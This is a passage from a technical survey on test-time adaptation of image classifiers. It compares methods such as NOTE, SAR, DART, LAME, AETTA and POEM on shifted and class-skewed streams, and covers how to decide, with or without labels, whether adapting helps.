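3. If its class is already among the most common, replace a random image of the same class with probability m/n. Here m is the number of images of that class in memory and n is the number seen so far. This spreads the stored images evenly over time.
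4. After every 64 test images, move the layers' statistics 1% of the way towards those of the memory, and take one entropy minimization step on the stored images.

Gong and colleagues tested each component with and without the other. The table shows the error.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, ordered | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-100-C, ordered | CIFAR-100-C, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN adaptation | 73.4% | 21.6% | 65.0% | 46.6% |
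| Ordinary BN layers with the memory | 27.5% | 25.8% | 51.7% | 51.3% |
| New layers with a random memory | 20.5% | 20.7% | 48.2% | 48.3% |
| New layers with the balanced memory (NOTE) | 21.1% | 20.1% | 47.0% | 46.4% |

The second row shows that BN layers can work well on an ordered stream when they take their statistics from a balanced selection of test images. This lowers the error on CIFAR-10-C from 73.4% to 27.5%, so most of the harm comes from the unbalanced batches rather than from the use of test statistics.

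The memory version also updates its statistics slowly, which could explain part of the improvement. ONDA, which averages BN statistics over successive batches without a memory, had an error of 63.6% on ordered CIFAR-10-C, so averaging alone was not enough there. On ordered CIFAR-100-C, its error was 49.6%, close to NOTE's. One likely reason is that CIFAR-100-C has only 100 images per class, so an average over recent batches covers more classes.

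Su, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation*, likewise argue that the variety of classes in the images used to compute the statistics matters more than the number of images. They use a moving average that gives the newest batch a weight m, and count a past batch as relevant while its weight is more than a tenth of the newest one's. At m = 0.1, this covers about 21 batches, or 1,344 images in batches of 64. With a smaller m, the average covers more classes but adjusts more slowly to a new corruption, so they choose m based on the batch size and the number of classes. Their method needs no source data or extra training.

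A random memory works about as well as a balanced one in the table because the ordered streams are balanced overall. A lasting skew is a harder test, since a random sample of a skewed stream is also skewed. Jang and Chung ran NOTE on their long-tailed CIFAR-10-C streams, where its accuracy fell only from 81.8% on the balanced stream to 79.8% at an imbalance ratio of 100. *DELTA*'s method, which uses moving averages and gives rare classes more weight in the loss, fell from 85.9% to 70.4%. Selecting images by class, unlike averaging, can therefore correct even a lasting skew if the predicted classes are mostly right.

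NOTE can lose accuracy on matched streams. Its error on shuffled CIFAR-100-C was 46.4%, compared with 40.3% for Tent. Removing the memory and raising the learning rate reduced NOTE's error to 41.0%, but choosing that version requires knowing that the stream is shuffled.

### A safer objective

SAR changes how the model learns from its own predictions. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) gives the procedure:

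1. Compute the entropy of the prediction, and skip the image if the entropy is above a threshold.
2. Find the small change in the trainable parameters, of length at most ρ, that would raise the entropy most, and compute the gradient there.
3. Apply that gradient to the original parameters.
4. Keep a moving average of the entropy. If it falls below a second threshold, which suggests collapse, restore the source model.

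The first step removes images that tend to produce large, noisy gradients. The next two favour "flat" solutions, where a small change in the parameters barely changes the entropy, so a misleading update should do less damage. SAR needs no source data, but computing a second gradient takes extra time. Its designers combine it with group or layer normalization, which does not use batch statistics.

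Jang and Chung tested SAR on a network with BN, which shows how well its objective works when the statistics remain skewed. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was 86.8% on the balanced stream, slightly above Tent's. At an imbalance ratio of 100 it was 68.2%, only 1.2 points above BN adaptation and 3.2 below the source model. Filtering samples and seeking flat minima therefore do little to correct skewed statistics. The test omits the change of normalization layer, which is an essential part of SAR, so it is not a fair test of the whole method.

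A different normalization layer is not enough without a safer objective either. Even on balanced streams, Tent failed on the group-normalized ResNets, and on CLIP it gained much less than SAR. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR with a bank of class prototypes and two penalties meant to stop the features from collapsing, which entropy alone may not reveal.

### Correcting the outputs for a known class mix

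The model's outputs can also be corrected directly. If the class proportions change from p_k to q_k but each class looks the same, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of class k by q_k/p_k and rescales the results to add up to one. Equivalently, the correction adds log(q_k/p_k) to the class score, or logit, which is why it is called logit adjustment. Consider a model trained on equal numbers of cars, lorries and bicycles, and an ambiguous image on a motorway:

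| | Car | Lorry | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Share in training | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Share on the motorway | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Multiply by | 2.4 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Result before rescaling | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Corrected probability | 78% | 19% | 3% |

The correction changes the answer from lorry to car, but in practice the motorway shares are unknown. ROID estimates them by averaging the model's predictions over the batch. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) explains that ROID then smooths each estimated share p̂_k to (p̂_k + γ)/(1 + γK), where K is the number of classes, and smooths more strongly when the batch looks balanced. With γ = 0.1, estimates of 80%, 15% and 5% become 69%, 19% and 12%, and the corrected probability of a car falls from 78% to 69%. Smoothing limits the damage from poor estimates, but it also weakens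 the correction when the estimates are accurate.

### Why fog defeats the classical estimate

Lipton and colleagues estimate class proportions with a confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. Suppose that on labelled validation images a model answers "car" for 90% of cars and 10% of lorries. If a fraction q of the stream consists of cars, the expected share of "car" answers is

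0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)

On a clear motorway with 80% cars, this is 74%. Solving the equation for q gives (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.8, which is correct.

In fog, the same model might answer "car" for only 60% of cars and 5% of lorries. The share of "car" answers on the motorway is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 49%. Applying the old matrix to this share gives an estimate of 49% cars, so a stream that is 80% cars looks balanced. On a balanced foggy stream, the estimate would be 28% cars, and correcting for it would make the model answer "lorry" even more often. More images would not fix these estimates, because the error comes from the matrix.

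BN adaptation can undo some of the fog's effect, but Jang and Chung's experiments show that it makes the confusion rates depend on the class mix. The confusion matrix and the class proportions are then each needed to find the other. Jang and Chung also tried a method from research on wrong training labels that estimates confusion without true labels, but it failed on these streams.

### Learning the correction in advance

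The label shift adapter of Park and colleagues is a small network that adjusts the classifier head to an estimated class mix. They train it on labelled source data for the training mix, a uniform mix, and the training mix in reverse. At test time, the method estimates the class mix from a moving average of the predictions. The adapter then rescales and shifts the features and changes the head's weights, with almost no extra computation.

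The table gives accuracy. The source model was trained on long-tailed CIFAR-10 (imbalance ratio 100) using balanced softmax. The test streams are CIFAR-10-C images in which the classes have the same frequency ranking as in training, equal frequencies, or the reverse ranking. The two skewed streams have an imbalance ratio of 50.

| Method | Same order | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.8% | 44.7% | 33.9% |
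| BN adaptation | 78.6% | 53.2% | 25.2% |
| Tent | 80.4% | 43.7% | 20.3% |
| Tent with the adapter | 80.4% | 53.9% | 30.3% |
| Instance-aware normalization | 76.2% | 62.2% | 49.7% |
| Instance-aware normalization with logit adjustment | 78.9% | 58.9% | 39.7% |
| Instance-aware normalization with the adapter | 80.6% | 63.3% | 71.6% |

On the reversed stream, both the skewed batch statistics and the classifier head reduce accuracy. Replacing BN adaptation with instance-aware normalization raises accuracy by 24.5 points, and adding the adapter, which corrects the head, raises it by another 21.9. With Tent, which still uses batch statistics, the adapter adds only 10.0 points and accuracy stays below the source model's, so correcting the head is not enough while the statistics are skewed.

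Logit adjustment helps when the stream resembles the training data but hurts on the reversed stream. This is probably because it estimates class frequencies from predictions that still favour the common training classes. It therefore overestimates how frequent those classes are, and the correction strengthens the bias.

BN adaptation also improves accuracy on the balanced stream by 8.5 points, even though the training data were very skewed. Adaptation can therefore help even when the stream's label distribution doesn't match that of the training data. BN adaptation hurt on a uniform stream in the skewed-head experiment, but there only the head was trained on skewed data, without balanced softmax.

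The adapter has a limitation that these streams do not test. Park and colleagues found training more stable when they reduced the estimated class mix to a single number, which measures how far the mix leans towards the common training classes. The adapter would therefore treat two streams with the same number alike, even if different classes dominated them.

#### DART

DART, from Jang and Chung, corrects the specific confusions that BN adaptation causes. It also has an extra training stage with labelled source data:

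1. Draw batches with many different class mixes from a Dirichlet distribution, and classify them with BN adaptation.
2. Compute the average prediction and the prediction deviation of each batch.
3. Train a small network to turn these values into a matrix W and a vector of offsets b, so that the adjusted class scores f(x)·W + b match the true labels.
4. On balanced batches, train the network to leave the scores unchanged.

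Prediction deviation measures confidence. For a prediction p over K classes, it is −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k, averaged over the batch. With ten classes, a uniform prediction scores 2.30, and one with 91% on one class and 1% on each of the others scores 4.15. DART needs it because the average prediction alone is ambiguous. As a batch becomes more skewed, the average first moves away from uniform. Under extreme skew, BN adaptation makes the predictions so uncertain that the average moves back, and the batch looks balanced again. The deviation keeps falling as the skew grows, so it distinguishes an extremely skewed batch from a balanced one.

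The table shows accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-10-C for different versions of DART on top of BN adaptation.

| Version | Ratio 1 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85.2% | 79.0% | 67.0% |
| Offsets only | 85.4% | 83.6% | 80.7% |
| Matrix only | 85.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Both, without prediction deviation | 81.8% | 78.0% | 81.9% |
| Both, with prediction deviation | 85.2% | 84.7% | 85.1% |

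The full version removes the harm without losing accuracy on the balanced stream. At a ratio of 100, it adds 18.1 points, and the offsets alone, which only make some classes more likely than others, recover 13.7 of them. At this level of skew, the distorted outputs evidently still contain most of the information needed to classify the images.

DART can train on clean images because BN adaptation causes similar confusions under different corruptions. The mix of classes in its training batches matters more. A version trained only on uniform and long-tailed batches did better on long-tailed streams but much worse on ordered ones.

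The training would have to cover far more class mixes for datasets with many classes, so for these Jang and Chung use a variant that first decides whether a batch is skewed enough to correct. Under the most extreme ordering, the variant raised accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 9.3% to 49.1%, above the source model's 41.5%. On ImageNet-C it raised accuracy from 3.4% to 8.2%, still below the source model's 18.1%.

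### Using neighbouring images

LAME, from Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, does not need an estimate of the class mix. It leaves the source model unchanged and adjusts the predictions within a batch so that images with similar features get similar answers. If the source model gives image i a probability q_ik for class k, LAME repeats the update

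z_ik ∝ q_ik · exp(Σ_j w_ij · z_jk)

until the adjusted probabilities z settle. The weight w_ij is 1 if the two images are near neighbours in feature space and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives an image 40% for car and 60% for lorry, and its three neighbours each have 80% for car. One update multiplies the image's probabilities by e^2.4 and e^0.6, which raises "car" to 80%.

On an ordered stream, an image's neighbours usually share its class, so their influence helps. In a mixed batch with many classes, an image may have no neighbour of its own class. Accordingly, Boudiaf and colleagues found that LAME gained 6.7 points on average on ordered streams but gave no benefit on balanced, shuffled streams, where it lost about 0.5 points at worst.

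The LAME evaluation used one group of settings per method across all seven test scenarios, which is more realistic than oracle model selection. With a ResNet-50, average accuracy was 52.1% for the source model, 55.7% for LAME, 49.7% for Tent and 49.3% for BN adaptation. LAME needs no source data or extra training, and it took about half as long as Tent.

Vianna and colleagues had much worse results with LAME. On balanced, severely corrupted CIFAR-10-C batches, it lowered accuracy by 35.9 points, to 17.2%. They used batches of 500 and a different formula for the weights, which may have let the neighbours outweigh the source model's predictions. On single-class batches, LAME raised average accuracy by 7.8 points, but with a standard deviation of 45.7. This suggests that it often pushed whole batches towards one class, sometimes the wrong one.

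LAME also can't repair damaged features. On ordered CIFAR-10-C, Gong and colleagues measured error rates of 42.3% for the source model, 36.2% for LAME and 21.1% for NOTE.

### Tests on recorded streams

Boudiaf and colleagues tested LAME on two video collections, ImageNet-VID and part of the TAO tracking dataset, keeping the frames of each video together. These are two of the three ordered streams averaged to get the 6.7-point gain. On the third, ImageNetV2 sorted by class, LAME gained 15 points. If the three streams are weighted equally, the average gain on video was only about 2.6 points, so the result on the artificially sorted stream greatly overstates the benefit on video.

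Gong and colleagues used three recorded streams: the rainy KITTI drives; HARTH, in which body-worn motion sensors record 12 kinds of activity; and ExtraSensory, which contains smartphone sensor data. In both sensor datasets, the test subjects were not in the training data. The table gives the error.

| Method | KITTI with rain | HARTH | ExtraSensory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 12.3% | 62.6% | 50.2% |
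| BN adaptation | 35.4% | 68.6% | 56.0% |
| Tent | 39.6% | 64.1% | 56.0% |
| LAME | 11.3% | 61.0% | 50.7% |
| NOTE | 10.9% | 51.0% | 45.4% |

BN adaptation and Tent are worse than the source model on all three streams, so their failures are not limited to artificial orderings. On KITTI they roughly triple the error. NOTE's 1.4-point improvement there is unconvincing because its error had a standard deviation of 3.6 points over three runs. Its 11.6-point gain on HARTH is larger than the variation between its runs, but the source model's error also varied by 8.5 points. The KITTI rain is computer-generated, so of the three streams, only the two sensor datasets have both a natural order and a natural shift.

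## Deciding without labels whether to adapt

Someone who knows that a stream is shuffled and balanced can expect adaptation to help against many corruptions. But users often have only a source model and unlabelled images, and must decide whether to adapt, which method to use and how strongly to apply it. A wrong choice can lower accuracy by more than adaptation would have raised it.

### Choosing the settings

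In the *Pitfalls* benchmark, poor learning rates or step counts could cut the accuracy of Tent and SHOT by more than half, and Zhao and colleagues saw this sensitivity on every corruption type. Even true labels did not fully solve the problem. In one experiment, the researchers let SHOT take many update steps on each batch, used the labels to pick the version of the model that classified the batch best, and passed that version on to the next batch. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary updates for the first few batches, then dropped quickly. Tent and NOTE had the same problem.

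This experiment uses labels only to choose between versions of the model, while the unlabelled loss still produces every update. The choice is also made without considering later batches. In a batch of 64, one more correct image raises accuracy by 1.6 points, so a version from step 40 can beat one from step 3 by luck, even though its parameters have moved much further from the source model. Adaptation to the next batch starts from those parameters, so the excess movement builds up. Zhao and colleagues tried to limit this movement by penalizing changes to important parameters or by randomly restoring some of the original weights. Both remedies helped somewhat, but they added settings that also needed tuning.

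In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) compared ways to choose settings without the full set of test labels. One rule picks the settings with the lowest prediction entropy on the test images. Another picks those whose predictions change least when the images are slightly altered, and a third picks those that leave the model most accurate on labelled source images. The table shows the resulting accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, where the source model scored 53.6%. EATA is a variant of Tent that skips unreliable and redundant images.

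| Method | Lowest entropy | Most consistent | Best on source data | 100 random test labels | All test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 5.3% | 59.6% | 59.9% | 59.2% | 60.2% |
| EATA | 21.0% | 58.6% | 61.8% | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| SAR | 11.7% | 48.8% | 59.5% | 59.3% | 60.0% |
| MEMO | 61.0% | 59.3% | 60.7% | 60.9% | 61.3% |

Choosing settings by entropy works very badly for the three methods that minimize entropy and keep their updates, because a collapsed model has very low entropy. MEMO returns to the source model after each image, so no setting can do lasting damage. Selection rules generally worked better when they measured something other than the method's own objective. This did not hold in harder tests, and only rules that used source data or a few test labels worked well in all the tests.

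### When unlabelled images cannot settle the choice

Better selection rules cannot always help, because the unlabelled images may not contain the information needed to decide whether to adapt. Jhawar and Wang prove this with two imaginary worlds in which the same three types of image occur equally often. The worlds differ only in how often each type is truly positive.

| Image type | Share of images | Source model | Adapted model | Truly positive, world A | Truly positive, world B |
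|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Positive | Negative | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 25% | Negative | Positive | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| 3 | 30% | Negative | Negative | 18.75% | 6.25% |

In world A, the source model misclassifies 75% of type 1 images, 67.5% of type 2 and 18.75% of type 3, for an overall error rate of 56.25%.

| | Keep the source model | Adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Error in world A | 56.25% | 25.00% |
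| Error in world B | 21.00% | 52.75% |

Adapting lowers error in world A and raises it in world B, but the unlabelled images are the same in both. However many of these images a selector has, it must therefore make the same choice in both worlds, or choose at random with the same odds. If the worlds are equally likely, it chooses wrongly at least half the time, and its error averages at least 15.6 points above that of the better option.

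A weaker limit applies when the evidence differs slightly between the two worlds. If no observable event's probability differs by more than 20 percentage points between them, any selector is still wrong at least 40% of the time.

The theorem doesn't show how often such pairs of worlds occur in practice. The evidence is enough to choose an option when the same one is best in every world compatible with it, and outside knowledge can rule some worlds out. For example, in the two-class Gaussian model, a shifted stream mean could come from fog or from a surplus of cars, but someone who knows from traffic counts that the classes are balanced can attribute it to fog.

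A selector that uses only averages over the whole stream cannot account for the order of the images, but reordering the same images often changed the best option in Jhawar and Wang's experiments.

### Predicting the best method before adapting

In *MORPHEUS*, Danilowski, Murphy and colleagues (2026) try to predict the best adaptation method in advance, since running every candidate would waste computation. They use the entropy of the source model's predictions and the geometry of its features, in particular how closely the features resemble "neural collapse", a pattern in which each class forms a tight cluster far from the others.

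Jhawar and Wang tested MORPHEUS and several selectors of their own on 675 CIFAR-100-C streams. Each selector chose among the same five options as in their reordering experiments. The selectors learned from streams with other corruptions, where the true error of each option was known, so they need labelled examples, though none from the new stream. The table shows how often each selector picked the best option and how much error its choices added compared with always picking the best.

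| Selector | Best option chosen | Average added error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Never adapt | 50.2% | 4.98 |
| MORPHEUS, entropy only | 53.0% | 4.14 |
| MORPHEUS, feature geometry (two versions) | 66.5–67.6% | 1.17–1.36 |
| Simple averages over the stream | 63.7% | 1.71 |
| More detailed averages over the stream | 65.0% | 1.25 |
| Averages plus changes along the stream | 76.6% | 0.31 |

Never adapting is the right choice half the time but loses 5 points on average, so the gains it misses must be large. The order-aware selector in the last row records how the source model's outputs change from one stretch of the stream to the next. It misses the best option on almost a quarter of the streams, but loses only about 1.3 points on each of them.

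The order-aware selector's advantage is clearest on the 82 pairs in which reordering strongly changed the best option. It changed its choice in 92.7% of these pairs, whereas MORPHEUS never did.

On DomainNet-126, a summary of 11 numbers describing changes along the stream reduced the added error to 0.03 points, while averages over the whole stream left it at 1.93 points, no better than never adapting. But this was an easy test for an order-aware selector, because the source model was best on every ordered stream.

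The advantage disappeared when Jhawar and Wang generated the CIFAR-100-C streams at random instead of building matched pairs. After retraining on such streams, the two feature-geometry versions of MORPHEUS added 0.21 and 0.29 points of error, and the order-aware selector added 0.34. Information about order evidently helps only when order often determines the best option. A user would therefore need to train the system on streams that resemble those it will process, which is hard to guarantee for an unfamiliar deployment.

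### Estimating accuracy after adapting

Another approach is to adapt the model and then estimate its accuracy. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) does this with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. It classifies each batch once with the full adapted model and ten times with dropout. The first estimate of the adapted model's error is the share of dropout predictions that differ from the full model's.

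This estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The dropout versions must behave like independently trained models, and their votes must be calibrated, so that when 70% of them predict "car", the image really is a car 70% of the time. A collapsed model violates the second assumption because its versions agree on wrong answers. Lee and colleagues therefore multiply the disagreement by

(H_max / H̄)³

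Here H̄ is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch, and H_max is its maximum possible value, ln 10 for ten classes. The factor is 1 when the predictions cover all classes equally and grows as they concentrate on a few.

This correction matters when adaptation fails. When Tent collapsed on a CIFAR-100-C stream with changing corruptions, the model's average confidence differed from its accuracy by 58.3 points, while AETTA's estimate was off by 5.9. Across six adaptation methods, AETTA's average error on such streams was about 6 points on the two CIFAR datasets and 9 on ImageNet-C. Some of that error is unavoidable because the accuracy of a batch of 64 images varies by several points by chance.

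Concentrated predictions can be correct on a skewed stream, but the correction treats them as a sign of failure. On the earlier stream with 70% of its images in one class, a perfect and confident model has H̄ = 1.27, which gives a correction factor of about 6. If dropout changed 5% of its predictions, the estimated error would be 30%. On the batch with 58 cars, the factor would be about 200, so AETTA could reject a good model because the batch contained so many cars. The average prediction can also mislead in the opposite direction, which is why DART needs its prediction-deviation signal.

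Lee and colleagues also used the estimates to decide when to restore the source model, which they did when the last five estimates were lower than the five before or when estimated accuracy fell below a fixed threshold. These resets raised accuracy by 11.7 points on average, compared with 8.7 for a rule given the exact times the corruption changed. Tent gained 36.8 points and EATA 48.6, but SAR and two other stable methods lost 5 to 6 points each because the resets discarded useful updates.

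#### Agreement between models

*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compares many models' accuracy on source data with their accuracy on shifted data. Under many shifts, the points lie close to a straight line when both axes are scaled by the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The rate at which two models give the same answer, plotted the same way, usually follows the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so we can use it to find the line and then estimate a model's accuracy on the new data from its known accuracy on source data. With a slope of 0.76 and no offset, for example, a source accuracy of 95% would correspond to Φ(0.76 × 1.645), or 89%, on the new data.

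A Gaussian model with two classes explains the line. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ)), where ±μ are the class means and Σ is the covariance within each class. If a shift multiplies the means by *a* and the standard deviations by *c*, the value inside Φ is multiplied by *a*/*c* for every classifier. Real corruptions also change the direction of the means, but BN adaptation largely reverses this. On noisy CIFAR-10-C images, it raised the cosine similarity between the clean and noisy class means from 0.69 to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction.

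Accuracy estimates are therefore better for adapted models. On CIFAR-10-C, their average error was 0.8 points for models adapted with Tent and 5.9 points for unadapted models. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, the errors were 2.3 and 13.5 points. Deciding whether to adapt requires comparing both accuracies, so the larger error for unadapted models makes the decision harder. Tent's 16-point gain on CIFAR-10-C is large enough to detect despite these errors, but a gain of two or three points might not be.

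The line also makes it possible to choose settings simply by picking those with the highest accuracy on source data. On Camelyon17, this came within 0.6 points of the best available accuracy on average, while choosing by entropy fell 32.3 points short. It worked less well for choosing learning rates on ImageNet-C, where it fell 9.7 points short because models with very small learning rates did not follow the line.

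The method needs several models and labelled source data, although 5% of that data worked nearly as well as all of it. The Gaussian argument also assumes that the class means stay symmetric around the threshold. Re-centring on a skewed stream breaks this symmetry, so estimates that are good on balanced streams may not be good on skewed ones.

### Adapting only when the entropy has changed

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, build the decision into the adaptation itself. Their method, POEM, tests continuously whether the model's entropies still look as they did on source data, and updates the model only to the extent that they don't:

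1. Choose a number ε between −2 and 2, based on earlier images only.
2. Classify the next image, and find the share u of held-out source images that have lower entropy. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply an imaginary stake, which starts at 1, by 1 + ε(u − 0.5).
4. Compute a corrected rank, u − ε·u(1 − u)/2, and update the normalization layers to move the image's entropy towards the source entropy at that rank.

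If the entropies have not changed, the bet is fair, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20. If every image has a u of 0.7 and ε is 1, the stake passes 20 after 17 images. At the same ε, an image at rank 0.9 gets a target rank of 0.855, a much gentler correction than that of Tent, which pushes entropy towards zero. When the entropies have not changed, ε stays near zero and the model barely changes.

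On severely corrupted ImageNet-C images, POEM raised a ViT's accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, compared with 62.2% for Tent. It also raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with group normalization from 31.4% to 38.9%, while Tent lowered it to 25.5%. On uncorrupted images, all the methods roughly preserved the ViT's accuracy, but POEM changed the model's parameters and calibration less than the others did.

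POEM needs unlabelled source images to establish the normal range of entropies. It detects a change in entropies rather than a loss of accuracy, and Bar and colleagues acknowledge that a new class mix alone could trigger unnecessary adaptation. This risk should depend on the classes. In the symmetric two-class model, positive and negative images have the same distribution of entropies, so POEM would not detect a new mix. But if cars are easier to recognize than cyclists, a motorway full of cars lowers the typical entropy even in clear weather.

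### Checking with a few labels

Labelling a small random sample of test images avoids most of these assumptions. The user runs the source and adapted models side by side on the live stream, labels the sample, and compares the two models' predictions on it. The following counts are invented for illustration.

| 200 labelled images | Adapted model right | Adapted model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source model right | 108 | 12 |
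| Source model wrong | 30 | 50 |

Adaptation fixes 30 errors and creates 12, so accuracy rises from 60% to 69%. The 158 images on which both models are right or both are wrong don't affect the difference. If adaptation made no difference overall, each of the other 42 would be equally likely to be a new error or a corrected one, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur only about 0.8% of the time. The standard error of the difference is

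√(30 + 12 − (30 − 12)²/200) / 200 ≈ 3.2 points

An approximate 95% confidence interval is therefore 3 to 15 points, which is good evidence for adapting. If the user had tested the two models on separate samples of 200 images, the same accuracies would have given an interval from about 0 to 18 points.

Detecting a small gain takes many more labels. If one model is right and the other wrong on 20% of images, it takes about 1,900 labelled images to distinguish a 2-point gain from zero.

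The sample should cover the whole period of interest, because 200 neighbouring frames may show only a few different cars. The adapted model must also receive the images in their real order and batch size, since either can change its predictions. The result applies only while the stream stays similar, so the user should repeat the check when the weather or traffic changes.

Labels can also test a correction for a new class mix. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, again uses an imaginary stake. Each labelled image multiplies the stake by the probability that the corrected model gave the true label, divided by the probability from the original model. In the earlier motorway example, the correction raised "car" from 35% to 78% and lowered "lorry" from 45% to 19%. A true label of "car" therefore multiplies the stake by 2.2, and "lorry" multiplies it by 0.42.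 If four such images were all cars, the stake would pass 20.

The user can stop at any time, but must choose the correction before seeing the labels. The original probabilities must also be calibrated, and fog could easily make them miscalibrated. Choi's experiments use simulated regression problems, so the method's performance on image streams is unknown.

When labels are scarce, their timing also matters. In *WISE-ATTA*, Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026) train the model on occasional labels during adaptation. They request a label when a batch has more confident predictions than most of the recent batches, and loosen or tighten this rule to stay within a labeling budget. They label the image in that batch on which the model's prediction differs most from that of a slowly updated copy of the model.

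On ImageNet-C, with no reset between corruptions, adapting with one label per batch of 64 images gave an error of 53.3%, compared with 70.9% for Tent without labels. Even one label for every five batches helped. On ImageNet-K, a dataset with a natural shift, using labels lowered a ViT's error from 66.8% to 59.1%. The benefit shrank sharply when labels arrived late, as they probably would if people had to provide them.

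Huzaifa and colleagues choose these images because they are useful for training, so they are not a random sample of the stream. A user who wants to know whether adaptation is helping would still need to label a separate random sample.
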